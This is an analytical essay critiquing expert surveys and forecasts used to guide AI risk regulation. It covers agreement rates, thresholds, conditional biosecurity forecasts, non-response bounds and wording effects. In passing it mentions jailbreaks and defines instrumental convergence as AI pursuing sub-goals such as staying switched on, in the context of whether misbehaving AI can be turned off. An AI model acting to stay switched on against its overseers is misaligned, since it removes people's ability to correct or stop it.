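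The two groups of experts answered different questions, so we can't tell how much bundling the measures increased agreement. But an expert who thinks only one measure in a package would work can still agree that the package would reduce risk. A legislator who relies on that result to require only that companies set up an ethics board may be choosing a measure that none of the experts thought would work.

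Two of the dropped measures were labels for AI-generated content and a ban on deepfakes of specific people. Participants had rated both poorly because they thought serious offenders would use other tools. These measures are most relevant to elections and public debate, one of the four risk areas in the final survey. Because the measures had been dropped, the specialists in democratic processes who took part in that survey never rated them.

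### What the 76 experts answered

In their main survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures "would effectively reduce" a given risk if providers of large general-purpose models implemented it. The experts rated each measure separately for the study's four risk areas, including disruption of critical sectors and harmful bias, for a total of 108 ratings per person. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know" or "not feasible". They were asked to assume that the measures were legally required, well executed and competently overseen. Finally, each expert chose the combination of ten measures they thought would be most effective.

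These are the eight measures that the researchers recommend as priorities. The first column of figures gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed, somewhat or strongly, across the four risk areas:

| Measure | Agreement that it would reduce the risk | Share counted as finding it technically feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incident reports and security information sharing | 70–91% | 98% |
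| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | 99% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% | 98% |
| External assessment of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% | 97% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 99% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% | 99% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% | 97% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% |

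Uuk and colleagues single out incident reports, risk assessments and third-party audits because more than 60% of experts agreed with them in every risk area and more than 40% included them among the ten measures they picked. Whistleblower protections and external assessment of testing also meet both thresholds, according to the study's figures. The order of measures with similar percentages means little. The 76 experts were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error around a figure of 62% would be about 11 percentage points either way.

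The second test is also weaker than it looks. An expert who picks ten of the 27 measures at random has a 37% chance of including any given one, so 40% support is barely above chance. Almost two-thirds of the experts chose third-party audits, which is far above chance.

The written comments are more useful than the ranking for judging where a measure would help. Many experts compared incident reporting to aviation's reporting systems, and several wanted companies to report near misses as well as actual harm, though one expected the recipients to receive more information than they could handle. Several thought that assessments before deployment suit concrete dangers, such as attacks on infrastructure, because a tester can look for a specific ability. A slow effect on public debate is much harder to find in a laboratory. Others warned that a company assessing its own product has a financial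 reason to approve it. Some experts observed that under staged release, where a company starts with few users and gradually admits more, a patient criminal can wait for the full launch.

These reasons help to explain why support for a measure can vary widely between risk areas. Agreement on filtering varies by 33 percentage points across risk areas, compared with 9 for whistleblower protections. A filter can block a request for malicious code, but it has no obvious way to stop a slight bias in thousands of ordinary answers. An employee may notice and report either problem. An authority responsible for one risk should therefore use the figure for that risk, not the average.

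### Ten measures at once

A ban on high-stakes applications ranked higher in the lists of ten than in the individual ratings. Researcher access, both basic and advanced, ranked lower in the lists, and restrictions on fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and transparent governance structures sometimes did too.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that a ban may work better alongside other measures, whereas access for researchers may add less once other measures are in place. The point about access is plausible, because independent researchers and official auditors would find many of the same faults. Uuk and colleagues also accept that the shifts may come from inconsistent answers in a long survey. A third explanation is that the two questions differ. An expert can agree with all 27 measures but choose only ten, so she may leave out a measure she likes if she prefers ten others.

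The lists of ten don't show that experts thought about how measures interact, because an expert could have copied down the ten measures with the highest individual ratings. To learn whether two measures support each other, the organisers would need four estimates of the risk: with neither measure, with the first alone, with the second alone and with both. The 27 measures form 351 pairs, so a study of this kind has to begin with a short list of measures.

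The list also limited the answers, because it contains only measures that AI companies would take. In the free-text comments, experts proposed strict fines, liability for damages, a tax on technology companies to pay for outside safety work, and a government-run research body funded by the laboratories. The panel as a whole did not rate these proposals, so there are no percentages for them, and a reader who looks only at the charts could wrongly conclude that experts prefer audits to liability.

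The study's finding that at least 91% of experts consider each measure feasible should also be read with caution. It counts everyone who did not choose "not feasible", apparently including people who answered "I don't know". The largest share choosing "not feasible" was 9%, for identity checks on customers. Experts were supposed to choose that answer only if the science was too immature for a robust version of the measure, so the figure does not account for money, staff or political support. Only 24 experts commented on feasibility, and some of them doubted that anyone can yet predict a model's dangers before training it.

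### The 2023 forerunner and the survey on thresholds

Jonas Schuett and colleagues had already asked AI experts to agree or disagree with a list of safety practices in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Uuk and colleagues cite that survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures and describe it as the only earlier study of expert consensus on such practices. They set out to fill two gaps in it. The survey did not distinguish between specific systemic risks, and it collected ratings without reasons, so it did not show what experts expected each practice to do.

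A later survey led by Schuett focused on one type of measure, thresholds, meaning predefined points above which further safeguards become necessary. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. A threshold can refer to the computing power used in training, to what a model can do, or to the estimated probability and severity of harm. The survey also covered "red lines", meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

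Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that different thresholds should serve different purposes, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model exceeds one. They were divided on these questions:

- what role thresholds based on training compute should play, since these are easy to measure but also easy to game and quick to go out of date
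- how to justify the level at which a particular threshold is set
- how many tiers of thresholds there should be
- whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, given how hard it is to measure the risks

On the first question, experts widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. This is compatible with the EU AI Act, under which training a model with more than 10^25 operations triggers extra duties but not a ban.

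The last division probably understates experts' doubts about thresholds. The survey had no direct question on whether thresholds are appropriate, and Schuett and colleagues warn that it may have implied that they are. An expert who thinks the whole approach is mistaken can still agree that any threshold should be verifiable.

The two surveys show that a measure can gain support while its hardest part remains unresolved. Between 51% and 78% of Uuk and colleagues' experts agreed that intolerable risk thresholds would reduce risk, on the assumption that a third party had set them and that companies would stop when they crossed them. Schuett and colleagues' experts had to consider where to set the thresholds, and they could not agree on how to decide. They also disagreed about what companies should do after crossing a threshold, apart from reporting it. An authority that cites the first survey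 as a reason to introduce thresholds would still need to settle how to set them and what companies should do after crossing them.

### Agreement, size and cost

The percentage of experts who agree that a measure would help doesn't show how much they expect it to help, so ranking measures by agreement can put them in the wrong order. In a hypothetical panel of 100 experts, 90 expect the first of two measures to cut the risk by 2% and the other 10 expect no effect. For the second measure, 60 expect a cut of 50% and the other 40 expect no effect. The first measure ranks higher on agreement, by 90% to 60%, but the average expected reduction is 1.8% for the first and 30% for the second.

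Costs can reverse the order again. If the expected harm is €1 billion a year, the first measure saves €18 million a year and the second saves €300 million. If the first costs €5 million a year and the second €400 million, only the first saves more than it costs, assuming that everything that matters can be measured in money. A regulator who knew only the percentages of agreement would also have chosen the first measure, but only by luck, because those percentages don't account for savings or costs.

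The conference participants rated how effective measures would be, which gave at least a rough indication of the size of the effects. Uuk and colleagues used an agreement scale instead, which works in the same way for all four risks but does not indicate size. An expert who is certain that a measure has a small effect may also choose "strongly agree".

The researchers state that high agreement on a measure does not necessarily mean that experts want governments to adopt it, because the survey did not weigh costs or wider consequences. Yet the same study recommends that regulators mandate reporting and independent oversight, which is a little surprising. There may be good grounds for this recommendation, but they have to include views on cost and enforcement, which the ratings do not cover.

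The instruction to assume good execution also limits what the ratings show. Several experts worried that auditors would lack independence, that no standard methods exist for many risks, or that external evaluations would become "rubber stamps". Experts who followed the instruction had to set these worries aside when choosing a rating, because an audit that rubber-stamps a dangerous model is not well executed. Their agreement that a measure would work is therefore partly circular, since assuming good execution already assumes some effectiveness.

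An authority can account for how well an intervention will be carried out if it has separate estimates for good and bad execution. Suppose a thorough audit cuts a risk by 40% and a superficial one cuts it by 5%. If the authority expects three audits in ten to be thorough, the average reduction is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%. The share of thorough audits depends on budgets, inspectors and penalties, and experienced inspectors may know more about it than AI specialists.

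*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round online Delphi study by RAND that asked about feasibility in a broader sense. In it, 24 experts based in the United States evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures. Overall, they had only limited optimism about feasibility. According to a short summary of the same title on ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that collects think-tank publications, the experts considered nearly all the categories desirable but doubted that the mandatory ones were achievable in the American politics of the time. That detail deserves some caution because it is second-hand and the summary gives the number of experts as 16 rather than 24.

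This result is consistent with the 91% in the earlier survey. Uuk and colleagues asked whether the science was mature enough and told experts to take the law for granted, whereas RAND's panel also had to judge how hard it would be to get a law passed and applied. RAND collected the answers in January and February 2025, more than a year before publication, and political feasibility can change much faster than technical understanding. RAND's study comes closest to the one that Saeri and colleagues propose as future work, a Delphi study in which experts would rate measures on both effectiveness and tractability so that authorities could compare costs and benefits.

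### Forecasts with and without safeguards

A conditional forecast estimates how much an intervention would reduce a risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave one estimate without special assumptions and others assuming that AI had acquired particular abilities or that governments and companies had introduced safeguards.

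The median expert, the one in the middle when all answers are put in order, gave these annual probabilities:

| Assumption | Median probability of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to perform a hazardous laboratory synthesis | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on suppliers of genetic material | 0.4% |

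In this scenario, AI raises the median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, or by 0.95 percentage points, and the safeguards lower it to 0.4%, or by 0.85 points. The safeguards therefore remove about 89% of the added risk (0.85 / 0.95). They also remove 68% of the total risk, and leave the risk a third above the 0.3% baseline. All three statements are correct, but a company that wants to release a model will prefer the first, and its critics will prefer the last.

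Unlike a percentage of agreement, these numbers can be used in a cost-benefit analysis. If AI reaches the assumed ability, a fall of 0.85 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 850 fewer expected deaths in 2028. A regulator that sees a one-in-five chance of AI reaching that ability would count 170 of those deaths, plus whatever the safeguards achieve if AI falls short. The same panel also forecast when AI would reach various abilities, and those forecasts can be used to check the panel's accuracy.

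The 0.4% forecast applies only if two measures are adopted together. The first is a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The second combines protection against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, with a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company can download them. The Forecasting Research Institute omits the proprietary requirement from its list of key findings and mentions it only further down. This requirement is probably the most contested part, because it would end the open release of such models. A government that introduced screening and jailbreak protection but allowed open release could not rely on this forecast to expect the full reduction.

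A combined forecast for screening and the measures on AI models also doesn't show how much risk each would remove alone. If screening alone removed 70% of the added risk, the measures on AI models alone removed 60%, and the two worked independently, together they would remove 1 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 88%. The separate effects add up to 130%, so no division of the 88% could give both correctly. An authority with power over only one of the two needs a forecast for that one alone.

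### Why two medians can mislead

The 0.85 points are the difference between two medians, and this is not the same as the reduction that the median expert expects. The person in the middle of one list of answers may be near the end of the other. In this invented panel of three, everyone has a baseline of 0.3%:

| Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction in percentage points | Share of added risk removed |
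|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 50% |
| B | 1.25% | 1.15% | 0.1 | 11% |
| C | 5% | 0.3% | 4.7 | 100% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 50% |

The medians of the first two columns of figures, 1.25% and 0.4%, match those in the real study and differ by 0.85 percentage points. But two of the three experts expect a reduction of only 0.1 points, and the median share of added risk removed is 50%, not 89%. The 1.25% is B's answer and the 0.4% is A's, so the subtraction compares different people as well as different scenarios. With other answers, the median reduction could be larger than 0.85 points. The 89% is therefore a fair summary of how the group's medians changed, but it does not show that a typical expert thinks the safeguards remove nearly all the added risk.

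Organisers can avoid this problem by calculating the reduction for each person first and then taking the median, provided the same people answer both questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* computed a ratio for each respondent in this way to compare AI-related catastrophe with catastrophe from any cause by 2100. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the expert medians were 10% for AI-related catastrophe and 15% for catastrophe from any cause. The institute puts AI's share of the risk at roughly two-thirds. Dividing the two medians gives about the same result, but the individual answers were needed to check this.

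### A forecast that assumes a law

A regulator wants to know what would happen if it introduced a law, but a forecaster who hears that a law exists also learns something about the conditions in which it passed. Governments often legislate after a scare, so news of a strict law on laboratories may be a reason to think that laboratories have become more dangerous.

This effect can be strong enough to make a good law look harmful. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious scare in the next two years. After a scare, the annual risk of disaster is 4%, and parliament has a 90% chance of passing the law. Without a scare, the risk is 0.5%, and the law has a 10% chance of passing. In both cases, the law halves the risk.

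Parliament passes the law in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of possible futures, and about 69% of those follow a scare. The average risk in the futures with the law is 0.69 × 2% + 0.31 × 0.25%, or about 1.5%. In the futures without it, only about 3% follow a scare, and the average risk is about 0.6%. A perfectly informed forecaster would therefore give a risk of 1.5% if the law passes and 0.6% if it doesn't, even though the law halves the risk wherever it applies. The bias can also make a law look more effective than it is. If careful governments are more likely both to pass the law and to run their laboratories well, the difference between the two forecasts will include the effect of the better-run laboratories.

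The same issue is clearer in forecasts that assume a research result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of a randomised trial on how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. They predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if the trial found a fivefold improvement. The trial itself would not make an outbreak more likely, but its result would reveal something about AI that was already true. It is easier to confuse evidence with effect when a forecast assumes a law, because a law both provides information and changes what people do.

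Experts in the safeguards study had to say how their forecasts would change if the safeguards were in place and AI's ability stayed the same, which encourages a causal reading of the question. Holding AI's ability constant removes one important source of bias, but each expert still had to imagine why major economies had agreed on screening. An expert who pictures a recent attack will give a higher forecast than one who pictures a routine trade agreement.

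Organisers can narrow this gap by giving the same reason for the law in both versions of the question. For example, they could ask for the probability of an epidemic if a screening law passes by a single vote, and then if it fails by a single vote. The two scenarios are almost identical until the votes are counted, so any difference between an expert's two answers should come mainly from what she thinks the law would do.

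## Who counts as an expert, and who answers?

In Uuk and colleagues' survey, 66 experts (87%) agreed that third-party audits would reduce risk in the area where support for them was strongest. The researchers had approached 303 people, after deciding what makes someone an expert and whom to list. The organisers of any panel take similar steps, then only some of the people they invite reply, and only some of those finish. If people drop out at any stage for reasons connected with their opinions, the result moves toward the opinions of those who remain.

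### From a definition to a list

Some organisers set a low bar. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) defined an expert as anyone who had completed a graduate-level course in responsible AI or written one peer-reviewed publication on it. Seven of the eight experts were students, and all were under 35. They only had to validate the scenarios for a survey, and they may have done it well, but an official who reads that experts checked the scenarios will probably imagine more experienced people.

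Saeri and colleagues asked for at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to work on AI governance and risk. Of their 272 experts, 228 met both criteria. A university post counted only if it focused on governance or risk. A professor who has built AI systems for twenty years but hasn't studied their risks because she thinks they are low would therefore not qualify, though a regulator might want to hear her view.

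Uuk and colleagues used purposive sampling, which means they picked people for their relevance instead of at random. They found these people through Google Scholar, papers they considered influential, colleagues' recommendations, and their own professional networks. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people quickly, but another team with other colleagues would have drawn up a different list.

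Conference records offer a list of experts that anyone can reconstruct. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. But a paper at such a conference shows skill in machine learning and is little evidence of what its author knows about power grids or epidemics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), based on an earlier survey of the same two conferences, acknowledges that authors who publish there may not represent even AI as a whole, since the field also includes roboticists and others who publish elsewhere.

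### Who answered in two panels

Uuk and colleagues published the make-up of both their list and their final sample, which few organisers do. The percentages are enough to work out roughly how many people in each group answered:

| Group | On the list | In the sample | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Non-profit sector | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
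| Junior level | 36 | 14 | 39% |
| Senior level | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| Living in the UK | 47 | 17 | 36% |
| Living in the US | 164 | 31 | 19% |
| Everyone | 303 | 76 | 25% |

People from industry made up 17.2% of the list but only 7.9% of the sample. Almost all respondents agreed that the 27 measures were technically feasible, but few of them would have to build the measures. Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may be missing practical knowledge, and that academics and non-profit staff may lean toward caution.

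Another 29 people, more than a quarter of those who started, did not finish the survey, and the researchers discarded their partial answers. The survey was long and ran in August. It also asked everyone about all four risk areas, so some people may have stopped because they did not feel qualified to judge measures outside their own field. If so, the survey lost some of its most scrupulous participants. Those who finished rated measures in all four areas, so the figures for disruption of critical sectors come from 76 people, only eight of whom specialised in critical infrastructure.

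Saeri and colleagues avoided that problem because their experts skipped the risks they did not know about. But people often study a danger because it worries them, and the researchers warn that experts may be particularly concerned about the risks in their own sub-areas. Experts from other sub-areas, who might have given a more balanced view of a risk, mostly did not rate it.

Their recruitment was also more open. They invited 826 people by direct email or through snowball referral, in which participants nominate colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants apparently came through a public self-nomination form or outreach in professional networks. Nobody knows how many people saw those calls, so the panel as a whole has no response rate. Snowball referral is also a problem because people tend to nominate colleagues whose work they respect and who may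 well share their views.

The researchers report that 79% of the 211 experts who gave a region came from Europe or North America. The share for the whole panel could be anywhere from 61% to 84%, depending on where the 61 who gave no region lived. Two experts gave Africa as their region, and three gave Latin America and the Caribbean. Nine experts worked for frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced models.

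The two panels also overlap. Of the 57 participants whom Uuk and colleagues thank by name, eight co-wrote the study by Saeri and colleagues, and many of that study's co-authors sat on its panel. One of the eight is Malcolm Murray, who led the cyberattack modelling described earlier. Elie Alhajjar, who co-wrote RAND's Delphi study, also co-wrote the Saeri study. AI risk research is a small field, so when two of its panels agree, a regulator has heard from fewer independent experts than the two totals suggest.

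### How much the missing answers could change

Response rates of 20 or 25% are ordinary, but they can still leave a great deal unknown. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) got answers from 15% of the people they contacted, and they cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%.

Let r be the share of the list that answers, m the share of respondents who agree, and q the unknown share of non-respondents who would agree. Agreement in the whole list is

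rm + (1 − r)q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, agreement lies between rm and rm + (1 − r). For audits, 66 people agreed, 10 did not, and 227 gave no usable answer. Agreement across the whole list of 303 would be 22% (66 people) if none of the 227 would have agreed, and 97% (293 people) if all of them would have.

This range is 75 percentage points wide because 75% of those on the list did not answer. The usual margin of error for a random sample of 76 would be about 8 points either way, and it would shrink if the sample grew. Doubling the list would not narrow the 75-point range if the response rate stayed at 25%.

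Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, derive these bounds for election polls. They recommend that a pollster who knows nothing about the non-respondents should report the midpoint of the range, because this makes the largest possible error as small as it can be. For the audits, the midpoint is 59%, which cannot be wrong by more than about 37 points, whereas the reported 87% could be 65 points too high. They also propose a "total margin of error", which for N respondents is

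½ √(r²/N + (1 − r)²)

One of their examples is a national poll from July 2024. Callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 answered. The published margin of error was 2.8 points, but the formula gives about 49 points.

The bounds are a worst case based on the answers alone, and elections have repeatedly shown that national polls are not off by 49 points. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who did not answer. Pollsters can check their assumptions at the next election, but the organisers of an expert panel have no such check, so they should at least state what they assume.

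One way to check a conclusion is to calculate how different the non-respondents would have to be to overturn it. A majority of the whole list agrees about audits if at least 38% of the 227 non-respondents do, which seems very likely given that 87% of respondents agreed. In the risk area where agreement about audits was lowest, at 62%, at least 46% of the non-respondents would have to agree, which is much less certain.

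### What would narrow the range

The most direct remedy is to contact a random sample of non-respondents again and press them for an answer. Suppose Uuk and colleagues had telephoned 40 of the 227, and 30 had answered, 18 of them in agreement. Whatever the other ten think, agreement among the 40 would be between 45% and 70%, which would put agreement across the whole list between about 56% and 74%. The calls would have narrowed the range from 75 percentage points to fewer than 20, not counting the sampling error from such a small follow-up.

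Getting the 30 answers is difficult. Müller and Bostrom made one of the few attempts in their survey of 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They pressed 28 non-respondents and got three replies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, told them that he would not answer because he considered the questionnaire biased. He refused because of his opinion on the survey's subject, and refusals of this kind distort the result.

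Organisers can also compare early replies with late ones. If 90% of those who answer at once agree with a statement, but only 75% of those who need two reminders do, the people who never answer may agree even less. This assumes that non-respondents differ from early respondents in the same way as late respondents do, but by more. The method works if people don't answer because they are busy, but fails if busy people answer late and sceptics delete the first email.

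A third check compares the known characteristics of respondents and non-respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In a similar comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that 91% of their respondents were men, against 89% of non-respondents. These results rule out a sample badly skewed by age or nationality, but not one skewed by opinion, since two professors of the same age in the same country may disagree completely about AI.

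Reweighting corrects for the characteristics that differ between those who answered and those who did not. Industry has less than half its proper weight in Uuk and colleagues' sample, so each of the six industry respondents could count about 2.2 times. This works only if those six resemble the 46 people from industry who did not answer. If the six were safety staff who all favoured audits, and most of the 46 did not favour them, reweighting would raise agreement from 87% to 88% even though the true figure was lower. Dominitz and Manski cite earlier work showing that weighting can increase bias in this way when the reasons for non-response are unknown.

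Preventing self-selection may be easier than correcting for it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey whose invitations to researchers revealed only that it was about AI, so people with strong views on consciousness had no special reason to take part. Only 6.2% of those invited ended up in the sample, but their reasons for answering probably had little to do with consciousness. This approach is harder to use for a panel on biological weapons, because people need to know the subject before they can say whether they are qualified to judge it.

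### Does knowledge raise concern, or concern lead to knowledge?

Who volunteers for a survey can greatly affect its estimates of catastrophic risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants in an online forecasting survey as mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, above 10% if machines come to outperform people at every task. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) puts the share with a comparable view at roughly 40% among the conference authors whom Grace and colleagues invited. The gap is large, though the two groups differ in more than how they joined.

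Field ran his own survey to find out what lies behind such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Nearly two-thirds had never heard of it or knew only the name.

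Participants who knew AI safety concepts better worried more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowing about instrumental convergence was weakly and negatively correlated with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23), with one answer accounting for about 5% of the variation in the other.

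Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. If he is right, a panel of well-read specialists is more worried because it is better informed, and a regulator should give its worry more weight. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary. If that explains the difference, choosing experts for their familiarity with safety research selects people who were already worried.

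In the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to show a real effect. This is limited evidence against the idea that hearing the case for concern is enough to make people concerned, because five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study and only 87 people continued past this stage.

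The sample may also have produced part of the pattern. It included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, they gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57, while the academics gave it 3.27. A panel with nine academics for every safety researcher would therefore average 3.1 and lean slightly toward "overstated", while a panel with equal numbers would average 2.4 and lean the other way, even though each group's views were the same. The overall average depends partly on whom the organisers recruit, and they could make this clear by also publishing the figures for each group.

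### Interests and incentives

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how well a filter works in practice and what an audit would disrupt. Their salaries, and often their shareholdings, also depend on what regulators decide. Excluding them would lose their knowledge, but readers can't account for their financial interest unless a study identifies which respondents work in industry. Researchers outside industry have stakes too. *Expert Survey* (2025) reports the views of 53 specialists on which areas of AI reliability and security deserve research. Its organisers could not tell whether respondents had favoured their own areas, because the answers were anonymous.

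The people who run a survey can influence it more than any single participant. Three of the six researchers behind Uuk and colleagues' study worked at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The team chose the measures, the experts and the wording, and then recommended that regulators make several of the measures compulsory. A fourth researcher, Rishi Bommasani, helped draw up the EU's Code of Practice, though the paper states that the study began earlier and was unrelated to that role. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, and the researchers were unusually open about the weaknesses of their sample, but it does make a repeat by a team with different sympathies more valuable than a larger survey by the same team.

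Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for Saeri and colleagues' study and reviewed its design, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper. According to the paper, the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. One of the questions was whether developers or users of AI carry the responsibility, and a bank that uses AI built by others has an obvious interest in the answer. I see no sign that this interest affected the responses, but a funder in that position would do better to have no role in the questionnaire.

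The paper lists 188 authors. Offering authorship is an easy way to thank busy people, and it may help explain why 79% of the panel completed all three rounds. It also attracts people who want their names on such a paper and puts off those who think the exercise misguided. After publication, panel members have a reason to defend the results, and many of the obvious people for a journalist to ask for an independent opinion are co-authors. The researchers point out that they collected the answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, which limits how much any one interest could influence the results. But readers therefore cannot see whether the nine employees of frontier companies answered differently from everyone else. Organisers can solve most of these problems by thanking participants in the acknowledgements instead and publishing results by type of employer wherever a group is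 large enough to keep its members anonymous.

### Specialists, forecasters and the people affected

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. The case for specialists is even stronger for risk models, because someone who has investigated ransomware attacks can point out that a model omits a step or that criminals carry out a step differently. Skill with probabilities can't make up for a missing step. But specialists in AI are not necessarily specialists in its dangers. A machine-learning researcher may know why a model makes mistakes without knowing how a hospital copes when its computers fail.

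Generalist forecasters have practice in turning evidence into numbers, and superforecasters have track records that anyone can inspect. They also have less at stake in the answer. A safety researcher may lose the purpose of their career if the risk from AI turns out to be small, and a critic who has spent years dismissing the risk may lose face if it turns out to be large. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. This difference alone doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, which has to be judged from their track records.

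People affected by AI seldom appear on either kind of panel. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research and governance, warns that researchers who survey only AI users leave out people who do not use AI or lack expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated affected members of the public among the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but the entry criteria kept such people off the panel unless they also worked on AI risk. A woman whose benefits stopped after an automated decision knows how long the appeal took and what she went without in the meantime, even if she knows nothing about machine learning. An expert who rates the severity of such errors has to guess at both. The woman also has as much right as any expert to say how much risk is tolerable.

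Knowledge of another subject is not a reason to ask someone for the probability that a model can design a virus. Averaging everyone's answers in one panel would waste what each group knows, and the result would depend on how many of each the organisers happened to recruit. Separate samples are more informative. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* sampled 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public separately, so readers can see where the two groups differ. A regulator could do the same with specialists, forecasters and affected people, and ask each group mainly the questions it is best placed to answer.

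## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

Two people with the same opinion can give very different numbers if they read different versions of a question. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning each panel member one of two versions. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

### Tests in which only the wording changed

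AI Impacts, a research group that surveys published machine-learning researchers, has run the best-known tests of how wording affects their answers. In its 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some participants estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first, but it was decades later. The participants who answered about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, which may have reminded them of obstacles, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap came from the word "occupation" itself.

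The researchers also used several versions of a question about human extinction. Some participants gave the probability that advances in AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause one of these outcomes. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet participants gave it a higher median probability in the 2023 forecasts.

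For very rare events, answers can also depend on whether the form asks for percentages or odds. Someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance has to write 0.0001% on a form that asks for percentages. If she writes 1% to mean "very unlikely", she overstates her belief by a factor of 10,000. A few such answers can dominate an average. If 100 people all believe the chance is one in a million and five of them write 1%, the average is about 0.05%, or 500 times what anyone believes. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared percentages with "1 in X" odds for extreme risks, members of the public gave far lower probabilities in odds. The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, because it is also easy to type too many zeros.

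### What counts as a catastrophe

On the severity scale of Saeri and colleagues, an outcome is catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion or an intangible harm such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". These outcomes differ in severity. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident would count as a catastrophe because the Japanese government's estimates of its cost exceed $100 billion, although it caused far fewer than a million deaths. The researchers suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. One of them, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, lists the deaths, the money and the intangible harms next to the headline figure of 10%. Anyone who quotes the figure should do the same, because a reader who sees only the word "catastrophic" will probably think of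 the deaths.

Some of the descriptions are also inconsistent. The top level for financial loss is labelled "Economic collapse to global economic collapse" but starts at $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert who relies on the label will give a lower probability than one who relies on the number. For infrastructure, the label is continental to global collapse, but the example is several countries without power. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal fits the example but hardly fits the label.

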